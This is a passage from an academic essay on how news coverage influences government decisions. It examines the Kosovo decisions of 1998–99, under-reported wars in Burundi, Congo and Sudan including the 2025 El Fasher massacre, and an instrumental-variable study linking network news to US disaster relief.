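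Madeleine Albright, by then secretary of state, had wanted to threaten force from the start. On 7 March 1998, soon after the fighting in Drenica, she said that the West would not stand by. In May Robert Gelbard, the American envoy to the region, proposed air strikes to Clinton's senior advisers. *How a President, Distracted by Scandal, Entered Balkan War* (Sciolino and Bronner, 1999) reports that the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, rejected the idea and that nobody else in the room supported it. Three weeks of heavy coverage had not won the argument for Albright's side.

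On 30 September the *New York Times* put a photograph of a dead villager from Gornje Obrinje on its front page, and the newspaper lay on the table when Clinton's advisers met that day. Richard Holbrooke, who was there, said in Frontline's *Richard Holbrooke* that the photograph had "a very real effect on the dialogue". The advisers decided to ask NATO to put its aircraft on alert, and to send Holbrooke to Belgrade with the threat. But Gellman dates NATO's first ultimatum to 24 September, two days before the killings. Winter was also coming, and a government note of 9 October, now in the Clinton Library (1998), cites a UN estimate that 50,000 displaced people were still living in the open. The photograph probably sped up a decision that was already close.

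### Racak

The evidence from January 1999 is stronger, because the same officials considered much the same proposal twice, four days apart. On 15 January Albright asked them to combine the threat of force with a demand for a political settlement. They refused and instead approved a strategy that officials nicknamed "Status Quo Plus". That day Serb forces killed 45 people in the village of Racak. William Walker, the American diplomat in charge of the cease-fire monitors, saw the bodies the next morning and publicly accused the Serbs of a crime against humanity. One of Albright's associates told Gellman that she faced little resistance when the officials met again on 19 January.

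Her plan went further than the threat of the previous autumn. NATO would bomb unless Milosevic came to negotiate, and a settlement would require him to withdraw most of his forces and let NATO troops police the province. The defense secretary, William Cohen, and the country's top military officer, Hugh Shelton, had been determined not to send American peacekeepers. They soon gave way, and Clinton accepted the plan.

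Like Robinson, Bahador treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials. He thinks unexpected pictures of suffering strengthen those who already want to intervene. Their opponents find it harder to defend waiting, and some undecided colleagues change their minds, which can tip the balance. Officials seem to have understood this at the time. One adviser warned Albright that if she did not get a threat of force within two weeks, she would never get one, "at least until the next Racak".

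The Racak massacre could have changed minds without the coverage, because Washington would have known about it within hours even if no journalist had gone there. Walker's chief of staff telephoned the State Department from the hillside and dictated a report, which reached Berger before dawn. Walker also called Berger's deputy at home. Albright first heard about the massacre on the news, when her clock radio came on at about 4:30 in the morning, but she had already made up her mind.

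The adviser's warning suggests that the coverage still mattered. The facts about Racak would not change in two weeks, so the two-week limit makes sense only if the adviser expected attention to fade. Albright also had to persuade people Walker had not telephoned, including members of Congress and the public in allied countries. In Boyer and colleagues' film, Berger recalled a much clearer sense in Europe and America after Racak that governments had to act.

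Milosevic told NATO's generals that the rebels had staged the scene. Malinowski complains that Western journalists ignored Yugoslav and Belarusian forensic experts who found no trace of a massacre. Helena Ranta, the Finnish doctor who examined the dead, wrote that nothing indicated they were "other than unarmed civilians". Clinton's advisers believed Walker, and that matters most for the study of media influence.

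Western governments had other reasons to use force. Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016) stresses the danger that refugees would overwhelm Macedonia and Albania and destabilise the region. The strategy paper of 15 January listed regional stability and NATO's credibility among its aims, and intelligence reports predicted a Serb offensive in the spring. These reasons explain why bombing was a serious option, but they already existed on the afternoon when Albright lost the argument, so Racak explains much better why bombing prevailed that week.

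The January decision was still only a threat. Holbrooke thought Racak would have justified immediate bombing, but NATO's members would have had to agree, and they chose talks. The Albanians signed the proposed agreement only on 18 March, and the Serbs refused to sign. As with the promise to defend Gorazde, coverage may have helped produce a commitment that later events turned into a war. Lekic (2009) studied CNN International and BBC World over the same three months in *The Role of Transnational Television in International Political Decision-Making* and reached a compatible conclusion, that media can affect how governments reach a decision more than the content of the policy.

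American intelligence reported soon after the October cease-fire that the KLA meant to provoke Serb atrocities to draw NATO into its fight. Malinowski adds that the guerrillas were especially keen to appear in news reports. The prospect of coverage may therefore have affected the fighting itself, though this does not make the rebels responsible for what Serb forces did at Racak. A comparison of broadcasts and decisions in Washington would miss any such influence.

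### The refusal of ground troops

Once the bombing began, Serb and Yugoslav forces expelled more than 850,000 Albanians from Kosovo and killed thousands, according to Human Rights Watch. NATO had gone to war to protect these people, and television now showed them in refugee camps across the border. Robinson studied the coverage from 1 April to 26 May. In those eight weeks, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran more than 1,000 articles on Kosovo, and Kosovo led the CBS evening news almost every day.

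Coverage was sympathetic to the refugees throughout. In April the two newspapers also criticised the government, because many people in Washington doubted that bombing alone could reverse the expulsions. Senator John McCain, a Republican, tried and failed to use a vote in Congress to force an escalation to a ground war. Clinton did not change his position, and did not even authorise the attack helicopters that NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had requested, which might have given the Albanians some direct protection. The air campaign was meant to make Milosevic give in, not to stop soldiers from emptying villages. Robinson therefore counts the decision not to send ground troops as a refusal to intervene in the humanitarian crisis, although NATO was at war.

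He concludes that policy certainty matters more than framing. Coverage was critical and sympathetic in both Bosnia and Kosovo, but the government gave way only in Bosnia, where its policy was uncertain. In Kosovo's case, good evidence from before the coverage began shows that the policy was certain, so that judgment does not rely on hindsight. NATO's planners had estimated in 1998 that an invasion of Yugoslavia could take 200,000 soldiers. A senior official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine called the numbers "a complete eye-roller" and said the option was then dropped. On 21 January 1999, Clinton and British prime minister Tony Blair agreed that ground troops could police a settlement but not fight a war.

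Officials had anticipated some refugees but had not expected Milosevic to try to empty the province. On 5 March Italy's prime minister, Massimo D'Alema, asked Clinton what NATO would do if air strikes failed and 300,000 to 400,000 refugees fled into Albania and on to Italy. Clinton looked to Berger, who said that NATO would keep bombing. On the first night of the war Clinton told Americans that he did not intend to send troops to Kosovo to fight. Berger later defended the statement, saying that there was no consensus for an invasion and that debating one would have divided the country and the alliance. Klaus Naumann, the German general who chaired NATO's military committee, thought that such public assurances helped Milosevic calculate his risk and so prolonged the war.

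Robinson's result accurately describes what happened, but Kosovo did not test the strongest possible media pressure. The pressure came mainly from newspapers, since CBS's coverage of the ground-war debate was mixed even in April, whereas the theory is mainly about television. Newspaper framing also became mixed after McCain's attempt failed. Journalists' criticism rose and fell with the debate in Washington, much as Bennett had found in coverage of Nicaragua.

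Robinson also infers that coverage can trigger the use of air power but not the deployment of ground troops. In a later overview for E-International Relations, he adds the Kosovo air campaign to the cases where media pressure could at most have had this effect. He attributes the limit to politicians' fear of casualties, since the public and the media may turn against a government whose soldiers start dying. That is plausible, but we can't tell from his cases whether the limit came from fear of casualties or from the government's certainty about its policy. The government was uncertain in Bosnia, where the proposal was air strikes, and certain in Kosovo, where the proposal was an invasion. He would need a case in which a government faced intense critical coverage while it was either undecided about a ground war or firmly opposed to air strikes.

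The distinction between air and ground forces is also too simple. After Racak, Cohen and Shelton dropped their objection to sending American soldiers to Kosovo as peacekeepers. If coverage contributed to that week's decision, it helped produce a promise of ground troops, though only on the condition that Milosevic agreed to admit them. The expected danger probably matters more than whether the forces operate in the air or on the ground.

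### Can both findings be right?

Robinson and Bahador agree on much. In January, senior officials disagreed about a policy that was visibly failing, and a threat to bomb was a limited commitment that many of them expected to work quickly. By April, the president had publicly ruled out an invasion, which would have been enormous and which his allies did not want. Coverage could easily have been decisive in the decision to threaten bombing without changing the refusal to send ground troops.

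Robinson and Bahador disagree about what makes a government open to influence. On 15 January Clinton's advisers had just approved a written strategy over one colleague's objections. In Robinson's terms that policy looks fairly certain, yet it lasted four days. Bahador's account requires only a serious advocate inside the government and a policy that others are prepared to reconsider. But stronger action also had advocates in April, when Clark wanted his helicopters and McCain wanted a ground war. Bahador counts influential legislators as part of the political elite whose disputes coverage can affect, so the refugee pictures should have strengthened McCain's position. Perhaps they did, but not enough to change the policy. Neither researcher says in advance how much certainty protects a policy, or how powerful its critics must be before pictures can help them.

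A third view is that governments influenced the media rather than the reverse. Thussu (2000), in *Media Wars and Public Diplomacy*, argues that CNN and other Western networks reproduced the agenda of NATO and the United States and built support for the war. CNN showed briefings by NATO, the White House and the British government live and in full, and most of the people it interviewed worked for NATO or the American government. Television discussed whether to bomb harder, send troops or block Serbia's oil. It hardly discussed whether NATO could legally attack a sovereign state without the Security Council's approval, or whether any Yugoslav government could accept the terms offered at Rambouillet. Journalists also repeated a claim that Serb forces might have executed 100,000 Albanians. By November 1999 UN investigators had found just over 2,000 bodies, though this was not a count of all the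 dead.

Thussu gives few figures for the balance of CNN's coverage, and most of the evidence comes from the bombing, so it does little to explain why Albright won in January. Thussu's account of wartime television is fairly convincing, though, and is easier to reconcile with Robinson's than it first appears. The newspapers that criticised Clinton in April wanted him to use more force, which a senator was already proposing. They were arguing about how to fight the war, while Thussu's complaint is that hardly anyone asked whether NATO should be fighting it. Peterson, in *CNN Selling NATO's War Globally*, notes that on 22 April Holbrooke praised American coverage as "extraordinary and exemplary", which an official would be unlikely to do if the coverage were forcing the government to act.

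Thussu's argument also makes Bahador's framing counts harder to interpret. The networks moved towards the Albanian side between March and September 1998, but Albright had publicly taken that side in the first week of March. Reporters may have been following her as well as the evidence of the massacres, in which case she helped shape the coverage that later strengthened her position.

Bahador accepts much of this in *Did the Global War on Terror end the CNN effect?* (2011). The publisher's summary of his book had described the media as "an independent factor with significant influence". The paper instead argues that journalists choose fairly independently which foreign crises to cover, but that their framing depends on what powerful people are already saying. It says that in northern Iraq, Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, someone in government was pushing for intervention before the famous pictures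 appeared. Bahador concludes that the CNN effect as people first imagined it, with outside pressure from the media forcing a government to act, "never actually existed". In his account, coverage influences disputes within the government by changing which side has the better case.

This preserves the claim that coverage can change policy. If Albright would have lost again on 19 January without the reports from Racak, the reports made a difference, even though she already wanted the same thing. But Bahador gives up the more startling original idea that journalists could impose a policy nobody in power had wanted. He credited the news media with pushing the West toward war in his 2007 title, but in his 2011 account Albright did the pushing and the coverage helped her. *Moving Media and Conflict Studies Beyond the CNN Effect* (2016) goes further and calls for a new framework, because there are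 now so many kinds of media and so many people using them.

The revised version is more believable but harder to test. In a large government somebody nearly always favours doing more, so after any intervention a researcher can find an official whose case the pictures helped. Bahador says that there was no intervention in Rwanda because no political elite was pushing for one, yet George Moose and Prudence Bushnell were arguing inside the State Department for a stronger UN force. He could answer that they were too junior to count, but he would then need to set the required seniority before looking at the outcome. Even Albright, who sat in the cabinet and had a plan that the allies could accept, did not win the argument until after Racak.

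## Burundi, Congo and Sudan: warnings and wars that got little coverage

Most conflicts get much less coverage than Kosovo, which took up 3 percent of the American networks' news time in the year before NATO's air war. On 21 October 1993, less than three weeks after the battle in Mogadishu, soldiers in Burundi murdered the country's first elected president, a Hutu. About 50,000 people died in the fighting between Hutus and Tutsis that year, and Livingston found that the American broadcast networks ignored the story.

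Burundi borders Rwanda, and knowing about one country would have helped reporters understand the other. In April 1994 the region's leaders met in Dar es Salaam to seek a peace agreement. Only CNN mentioned the meeting. Rwanda's president was flying home from it when attackers shot down his plane. Livingston argues that anyone trying to explain the massacres needed to know that Hutu extremists feared the talks would succeed. He suspects that journalists pass over such crises because they consider them normal in some regions.

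Most studies of the CNN effect start from an intervention, or from a massacre so famous that people ask why nobody intervened. Few cover wars like Burundi's, although these are the obvious place to learn what governments do when hardly anyone is filming.

### Coverage compared with need

The neglect of Burundi was not unusual. Livingston searched the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, ABC, CNN and National Public Radio for mentions of 13 countries with severe humanitarian emergencies, from January 1995 to mid-May 1996. Bosnia had 13 percent of the people at risk but drew 44 to 67 percent of the mentions, depending on the outlet. Sudan had slightly more people at risk, but ABC mentioned it only eight times. Dividing the newspaper counts by the number of people at risk makes the pattern clearer.

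| Country | People at risk (millions) | Mentions in the *New York Times* | Mentions per million at risk | Mentions on ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiti | 0.9–1.3 | 654 | 500–730 | 89 |
| Bosnia | 3.7 | 2,633 | 710 | 833 |
| Iraq | 1.3–4 | 839 | 210–650 | 150 |
| Rwanda | 2.5 | 401 | 160 | 49 |
| Somalia | 4 | 312 | 80 | 69 |
| Afghanistan | 4 | 274 | 70 | 19 |
| Sudan | 4 | 190 | 50 | 8 |
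| Ethiopia | 3–4 | 15 | 4–5 | 0 |

American troops or aircraft were operating in the top three countries for much of this time. Livingston concludes that official action typically triggers coverage, and that coverage follows American soldiers. There were also other reasons for interest, since Haitian refugees could reach Florida by boat and Iraq was in the news for its weapons as well as its hungry children.

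Bahador made a longer comparison in the 2011 article that revised his view of Kosovo. He took death tolls for eight conflicts from a database at Uppsala University and searched three American broadcasters and three newspapers (the *New York Times*, the London *Times* and Japan's *Daily Yomiuri*) for each country's name alongside words such as "war" and "massacre". From 1995 to 2001, the Democratic Republic of Congo had 27.4 percent of the deaths and 3.3 percent of the stories. That is a coverage-to-deaths ratio of 0.12, where 1 would mean the two shares were equal.

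| Conflict | Deaths, 1995–2001 | Stories | Ratio | Deaths, 2002–2008 | Stories | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congo | 24,263 | 3,768 | 0.12 | 9,489 | 2,473 | 0.10 |
| Afghanistan | 22,713 | 14,342 | 0.49 | 16,421 | 38,718 | 0.90 |
| Sudan | 14,656 | 2,367 | 0.13 | 20,413 | 5,805 | 0.11 |
| Former Yugoslavia | 14,623 | 45,119 | 2.4 | 0 | 10,309 | – |
| Rwanda | 10,307 | 3,859 | 0.29 | 369 | 2,598 | 2.7 |
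| Somalia | 1,012 | 2,686 | 2.1 | 6,266 | 3,739 | 0.23 |
| Israel–Palestine | 755 | 24,330 | 25 | 4,402 | 35,671 | 3.1 |
| Iraq | 242 | 16,990 | 55 | 26,545 | 119,998 | 1.7 |

If anything, Congo's ratio is too high. The Uppsala database includes only documented violent deaths and leaves out people who died because the war had cut them off from food and medicine. Coverage of Congo also barely changed with the number of deaths. The six outlets ran 396 stories in 2002, when the database records 4,061 deaths, and 399 in 2008, when it records 801. The former Yugoslavia, which had no recorded conflict deaths after 2001, still got more stories than Congo and Sudan combined.

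Bahador finds that the strongest influence on coverage is whether Western forces are involved. His best evidence is Afghanistan, where about as many people died in 2001 as in 2000, but the number of stories rose from 754 to 10,862 because American forces invaded that autumn. He uses Somalia to distinguish the effect of troops from that of government interest in general. Washington treated Somalia as part of its war on terror, especially after an Islamist movement took over much of the country in 2006, but it did not send an army, and coverage barely changed.

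The Afghan figures are weaker evidence than they look, because al-Qaeda, based in Afghanistan, had just killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and American newspapers would have written about the country that autumn even without an invasion. Bahador also has to count Israel's army as Western to fit the Israeli–Palestinian conflict into the pattern. It is safer to make the broader claim that coverage follows the involvement of people whom Western editors and readers think of as their own.

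### Coverage that comes late

The media may also cover a war at the wrong time. In *Focus on the CNN Effect Misses the Point*, the political scientist Peter Viggo Jakobsen (2000) argues that the debate over how coverage affects decisions to send or withdraw troops has distracted researchers from a much larger effect. He argues that the media ignore most conflicts most of the time, and when they do cover one, they cover the violence and almost nothing before or after it. Because funding follows coverage, he says, donors in the 1990s moved money from preventing wars and rebuilding countries, where each dollar does more good, to emergency relief. Even the relief went to the wrong places, in his account, because need did not determine which emergencies got covered.

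Jakobsen's effect could operate through hundreds of small budget decisions, without television footage changing any president's mind. A study of intervention would never detect this, and it is also hard to prove. The wars of the 1990s would have increased relief spending even without television, and prevention is hard to fund anyway because a minister cannot show that it stopped a war.

His claim about timing is easier to check, and Bahador's yearly figures for Sudan support it. Deaths there more than doubled from 2002 to 2003, as war spread through the western region of Darfur, but the number of stories fell from 429 to 374. An American television producer told the International Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, that the three priorities in foreign news since the spring of 2003 had been "Iraq, Iraq and Iraq". Coverage of Sudan tripled in 2004 and peaked in 2006, when recorded deaths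 were about a third of the 2004 figure.

The delay matters because governments have the most options early in a crisis. Rebecca Hamilton's *Atrocity Prevention in the New Media Landscape* divides a crisis into the period before violence, the first outbreak and the long continuation. Before the violence, diplomats can still mediate or make threats, and governments don't have to consider sending soldiers. Hamilton, a law professor who used to report from Sudan, thinks coverage of this period has also suffered most. At least twenty American news organisations closed their foreign bureaus between 1998 and 2011. A resident correspondent has the contacts to notice that something is wrong, while a freelancer on a short trip tends to cover the fighting because editors pay for that.

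She admits that good early reporting guarantees nothing. Edgar Mowrer, the *Chicago Daily News* correspondent in Berlin, had spent a decade building sources by the time Hitler took power in 1933, and he warned about the persecution of Jews from the start.

### Whether anyone warns, and whether officials listen

Histories of genocide usually say, as Hamilton does, that governments were warned and ignored the warnings for political reasons. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, found this claim so common that he began to doubt whether the warnings were really so plentiful and so good.

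In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) distinguish a warning from a sign. A warning has to make a claim about what is coming, and somebody has to believe it. CNN's mention of the Dar es Salaam meeting was at most a sign, because it did not tell viewers that an agreement might provoke the extremists. Meyer and Otto think a warning's success depends partly on the source's credibility, the content of the message and how the source delivers it. They advise people who want to warn governments to find out which officials matter and build relationships with them well in advance. Organisations that cannot credibly say what a government should do are better off sticking to accurate reporting, since bad advice damages their reputation.

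Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Outside-In Warnings*, note that research on the media and foreign policy had concentrated on crises and wars already under way and offered little on journalists as sources of warning. They examined how newspapers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany had warned about eight crises, surveyed analysts, and interviewed correspondents, editors, officials and charity staff. An earlier report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1997) had found that ministers and officials instinctively doubt what they read in the news, however strongly reporters believe in their own influence. It also complained of a drift towards comment and second-hand information. If that is right, closing a foreign bureau both reduces the number of warnings and makes those still printed less believable.

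The wider project compared warnings from journalists, charities, diplomats and intelligence analysts. *Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) looks closely at Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Meyer says in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that the study challenges accounts that mainly blame officials for being unreceptive or lacking political will. What persuades officials depends on the conflict, the politics of the moment and their relationship with the person warning them.

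Meyer's argument helps correct for hindsight. A historian who goes through the files after a genocide will find the memo that predicted it, but the official who received that memo also had others about countries where nothing happened. Hamilton makes a similar point about the number of places that show risk factors at any one time. Still, Meyer's argument best explains failures where the warnings were vague, disputed or buried. It explains less well why a government would receive a clear warning, repeat it in public and then do very little.

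### Sudan since April 2023

Sudan is one such case. In April 2023 fighting broke out between the national army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Darfur militias. By September 2024, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024), 11 million people had fled their homes. Estimates of the dead ranged widely, from 15,000 to 150,000, because the official count relied on hospital records and four out of five hospitals had shut.

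Bahador quotes an American diplomat who called Sudan in the 1990s "Somalia without CNN", and the description still fits. In the year to September 2024, the *New York Times* ran almost ten times as many articles featuring Gaza as featuring Sudan, and over 13 times as many about Ukraine. In the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report* (2025), which covers 78,667 English-language articles on ten crises, Gaza averaged 58.5 articles a day and Ukraine 19.4.

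Some of the most quoted figures exaggerate the gap in coverage between rich and poor countries. Vision of Humanity's *Sudan's renewed genocide warnings* gives a median of 1,663 articles per death in high-income countries and 17.4 in low-income ones. Part of that difference arises because a rich country with an ordinary amount of news and only two conflict deaths gets a very high ratio. A plain count of articles avoids this problem. According to Vision of Humanity's *Unequal attention*, in 2014 the *New York Times* ran 134 articles on the Gaza war in one month and averaged more than 70 a month on Ukraine in the first half-year of fighting. The civil war in the Central African Republic got four or five a month, although it caused at least twice as many deaths.

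El Fasher was the army's last big stronghold in Darfur, and the RSF besieged it for about eighteen months. In June 2024 the UN Security Council demanded an end to the siege. In January 2025 the American government declared that the RSF had committed genocide in Darfur. In early October 2025 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action to prevent ethnic killings in the city. The RSF captured El Fasher on 26 October and massacred civilians.

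These were good warnings by Meyer and Otto's standards. They specified the place, the likely killers and the likely victims, and they came from sources, including a government, that other governments could hardly call unreliable. But they included no credible answer to who would stop the RSF, or how.

Sudan briefly became a leading story once the city had fallen. Researchers at Yale University released satellite images of what appeared to be bodies and bloodstained ground. Governments then did somewhat more. The UN Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry, the European Union imposed sanctions on the RSF's second-in-command, and American diplomats pressed for a truce. On 19 November President Trump said that he would start working on Sudan. This looks like an agenda-setting effect, but Trump said he was acting because the Saudi crown prince had asked him to. Turkey's part in the Kurdish crisis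 of 1991 made it similarly hard to isolate the effect of coverage. Trump had reasons to flatter a visiting ally, so his explanation is no more conclusive than Scowcroft's.

None of this helped El Fasher much. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) quotes a resident who returned to find the city destroyed and largely abandoned, "as if a tsunami had hit". Radio Dabanga's *El Fasher massacre one year on* (2026) reports that in October 2026 four Sudanese human rights groups were still calling for independent investigations and the protection of civilians. Ahmed's *El Fasher, a year later* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over how many people died.

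By then officials had already issued warnings about another city, El Obeid, which the RSF and its allies were gathering to attack in June 2026. The American government expressed "deep concern" about possible atrocities, as did the UN's human rights chief and a group of international charities. Michelle Gavin of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), called the El Fasher massacres predictable and accused the world of preparing to repeat its mistakes. She complained that everyone had given warnings but nobody was acting on them.

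### Did low coverage cause the inaction?

The governments that failed to act over El Fasher had issued some of the warnings themselves, so lack of information cannot explain their inaction. If low coverage contributed, it did so by making inaction less politically risky, because voters who never hear about a siege will not ask a minister why it is still going on.

Counts of coverage cannot show whether coverage influenced governments, since they would look much the same if governments had led and journalists had followed. Livingston and Bahador both find that coverage follows Western troop deployments. If so, a war that Western governments stay out of will get little coverage for that reason. Bahador explains the lack of intervention in Rwanda by saying that nobody in power was pushing for it, and he extends this explanation to Congo and Afghanistan. Indexing would predict little newspaper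 coverage for the same reason. However, Bahador does not document low coverage of either country, and the UN did send peacekeepers to Congo from 1999 despite very little coverage.

There is also good evidence that media coverage and government attention have shared causes. From the start of 2024 up to September, British government press releases mentioned Ukraine 470 times and Sudan 60 times. The *New York Times* showed roughly the same preference. The two are unlikely to have been copying each other. Both probably thought that a Russian invasion in Europe mattered more to their audiences than a civil war in Africa. In the Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don’t make headlines*, Samuel Getachew, an Ethiopian-Canadian journalist, says an Ottawa editor once turned down his reporting as too fringe because most of the paper's readers were white and not interested in Ethiopia. A politician could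 easily make the same calculation about voters.

Danger keeps reporters and relief workers out of the same places. More than 30 journalists have died in Sudan's war, according to Nieman Reports' *Sudan’s Journalists Risk Everything to Cover a War the World Ignores*. Neighbouring governments also restrict reporting. Ethiopia revoked the credentials of three Reuters journalists after the agency alleged that the government was helping to train the RSF. Funding cuts can reduce both relief and coverage. The White House's 2025 cuts to USAID, the American aid agency, took away relief money and affected a media budget of $268 million a year, which had supported more than 700 news organisations worldwide.

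The Norwegian Refugee Council's yearly list of neglected displacement crises, which campaigners often cite, does little to show whether low media coverage causes low funding or weak political will. The council ranks crises by combining media attention, funding and political will into one score, so those at the top are bound to lack all three, whether or not one lack causes another. All ten crises on the list for 2024 had negligible coverage, and eight were in Africa.

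Comparing Sudan at different times is more promising. Coverage tripled in 2004, and that September Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, declared the killing in Darfur genocide. Coverage and official concern rose together, so it is unclear which caused the other. Any effect of the coverage was limited, since the United States sent no troops to Darfur. Gaza suggests a similar limit. The war there lasted two years, even though it drew three times as many articles a day as Ukraine.

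More coverage before October 2025 would therefore have been very unlikely to bring Western soldiers to El Fasher. It might, however, have pushed Washington and London to confront the United Arab Emirates over reports that it armed the RSF, which would not have put soldiers at risk. UN experts have called these reports credible, and the Emirates deny them. The Emirates are a close partner of both governments, so each had a reason to avoid a public quarrel over the weapons. Eighteen months of evening news coverage of the siege would have made that quarrel harder to avoid.

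## Disaster relief, 1968 to 2002: a natural experiment on news and aid

To test whether news coverage changes what governments do, researchers can compare similar natural disasters that received different amounts of coverage. This comes closer to an experiment than studying the siege of El Fasher, which nobody can rerun with more coverage. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and the American government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm had struck India when there was less other news. The networks reported it, and two days later the American ambassador, Richard Celeste, declared it a disaster,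 which released relief money.

Two storms could differ by chance, but Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They included floods, storms, epidemics, earthquakes and droughts, but not wars. They counted a disaster as covered if the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN mentioned the country and the type of disaster between two days before it began and 40 days after. About 10 percent of the disasters were covered, most of them on only one day. USAID's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 percent.

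### Why a plain correlation proves nothing

Disasters covered on the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief than comparable disasters that were not. Older research relied on similar figures. Scott and colleagues cite a study of American disaster aid in which each additional *New York Times* story was associated with another half-million dollars. According to the study, one article was worth more aid than 1,500 deaths.

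But the worst disasters attract both reporters and relief workers anyway. When Eisensee and Strömberg adjusted for the numbers of people killed and affected, the 29-point gap fell to between 13 and 16 points. It might shrink further if they could adjust for everything else that makes one disaster worse than another, such as how desperate the survivors are. Officials may also tip off reporters about disasters they already intend to help with.

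The ideal test would be to toss a coin for each disaster, have the networks report it only if the coin came up heads, and compare how often the two groups got relief. The instrumental-variable method uses something in the world that works like the coin. This "instrument" must change the coverage without affecting the relief decision in any other way.

To study how news coverage affects disaster aid, Eisensee and Strömberg used other big stories, which push smaller ones out of a broadcast of fixed length. The Olympic Games are a good example, because holding them in Barcelona doesn't change how much damage a flood does in Bangladesh.

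Only 448 of the disasters happened close enough to an Olympics to be useful, so the researchers added a second instrument, news pressure, which measures how much other news competes for airtime on a given day. They added up the time each broadcast gave to its top three segments, took the median across the networks, and averaged the result over the 40 days after the disaster. On 5 August 1968, for example, ABC gave its top three segments 490 seconds, CBS 430 and NBC 600. News pressure that day was the median, 490 seconds, or just over eight minutes, which is close to normal. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three segments averaged sixteen and a half minutes, and NBC reported nothing else.

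News pressure is low in early summer and high in autumn, and storms and floods are also seasonal. The researchers therefore adjusted for the month, as well as the year, country and type of disaster.

### From lost airtime to lost relief

| Other news at the time | Change in the chance of coverage | Change in the chance of relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more minute of news pressure | −1.63 points | −1.19 points |
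| Olympic Games under way | about −5 points | about −6 points |

Economists call the effect on coverage the first stage and the effect on relief the reduced form. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the effect of coverage on relief. Suppose 1,000 disasters happen when news pressure is one minute higher than usual. The networks then cover about 16 fewer of them, and the relief office helps about 12 fewer. If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, those 12 must be among the 16 that lost coverage. The exact division, 1.19 by 1.63, gives 0.73, so nearly three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief.

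The same division for the Olympics gives about 1.1, which would mean that more disasters lost relief than lost coverage. That is impossible if the Olympics affect relief only through coverage, so these estimates are clearly rough. Using both instruments, Eisensee and Strömberg get 0.82, or 0.68 after adjusting for the severity of the disasters. They summarise this as an effect of around 70 percentage points. The margin of error on the 0.68 runs from below 0.2 to above 1, so the study is good evidence that coverage affects relief, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

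The method would fail if big stories affected relief other than through news coverage of the disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, officials may have been too busy to think about floods abroad. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this by dropping the one-third of each year's disasters that had the highest news pressure. The remaining cases compare ordinary news periods with dull ones, and it is hard to see why a dull news period would in itself make an ambassador more willing to declare a disaster. The estimate stayed about the same, though it became much less precise. They also dropped the four most political summer Olympics, including the boycotted Games of 1980 and 1984, and the effect of the Games on relief did not change.

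The estimate of 0.68 is about five times the plain correlation with the same adjustments, which was 0.13. A gap that large can be a sign that the instrument affects the outcome by another route. Eisensee and Strömberg instead argue that the two numbers apply to different disasters.

Some disasters, such as the researchers' example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, get relief whatever the networks do. Many others are so small that no amount of airtime would bring help. Other news can only affect the coverage of disasters in between, which the networks report on a slow day and drop on a busy one. The 70-point effect applies only to these disasters, and they are probably also the ones for which the relief decision could go either way. The researchers think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

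To have the same chance of relief, a disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

### Which disasters get noticed

Eisensee and Strömberg also calculated how many deaths in each type of disaster give the same chance of news coverage as one death in a volcanic eruption.

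| Type of disaster | Share on network news | Share receiving relief | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

The study's introduction says that 40,000 people must die in a drought for every person killed by a volcano for the two disasters to have the same chance of coverage. According to the study's own results, 40,000 is the figure for food shortages, and the figure for droughts is about 2,400. Even the figure for food shortages is uncertain, because the data include only 38 of them. A tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points, so it takes several such increases to close the 64-point gap between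 a food shortage and a volcano. An error of ten points in that gap would change the ratio by a factor of five or more, which makes the ranking of disasters more believable than the ratios. Andrew Natsios, who had used reporters to publicise the Somali famine, wrote in 1995 that famines offer fewer spectacular events to report than earthquakes do.

The relief office sent aid to 30 percent of droughts despite their low coverage, a higher share than for volcanoes or earthquakes. Officials were clearly considering need as well as television coverage, and the study implies only that they would have helped in more droughts if the networks had reported them.

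A disaster in Africa needed about 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of news coverage. Coverage of wars is similarly uneven.

Recent evidence shows that the preference for earthquakes has persisted since the evening news lost its dominance. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, examined 3,769 disasters and 135 million articles published since 2016 by news sources in 123 countries. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign coverage of the affected country rose by 7.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent after wildfires and 1.3 percent after storms. Fetzer and Garg found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

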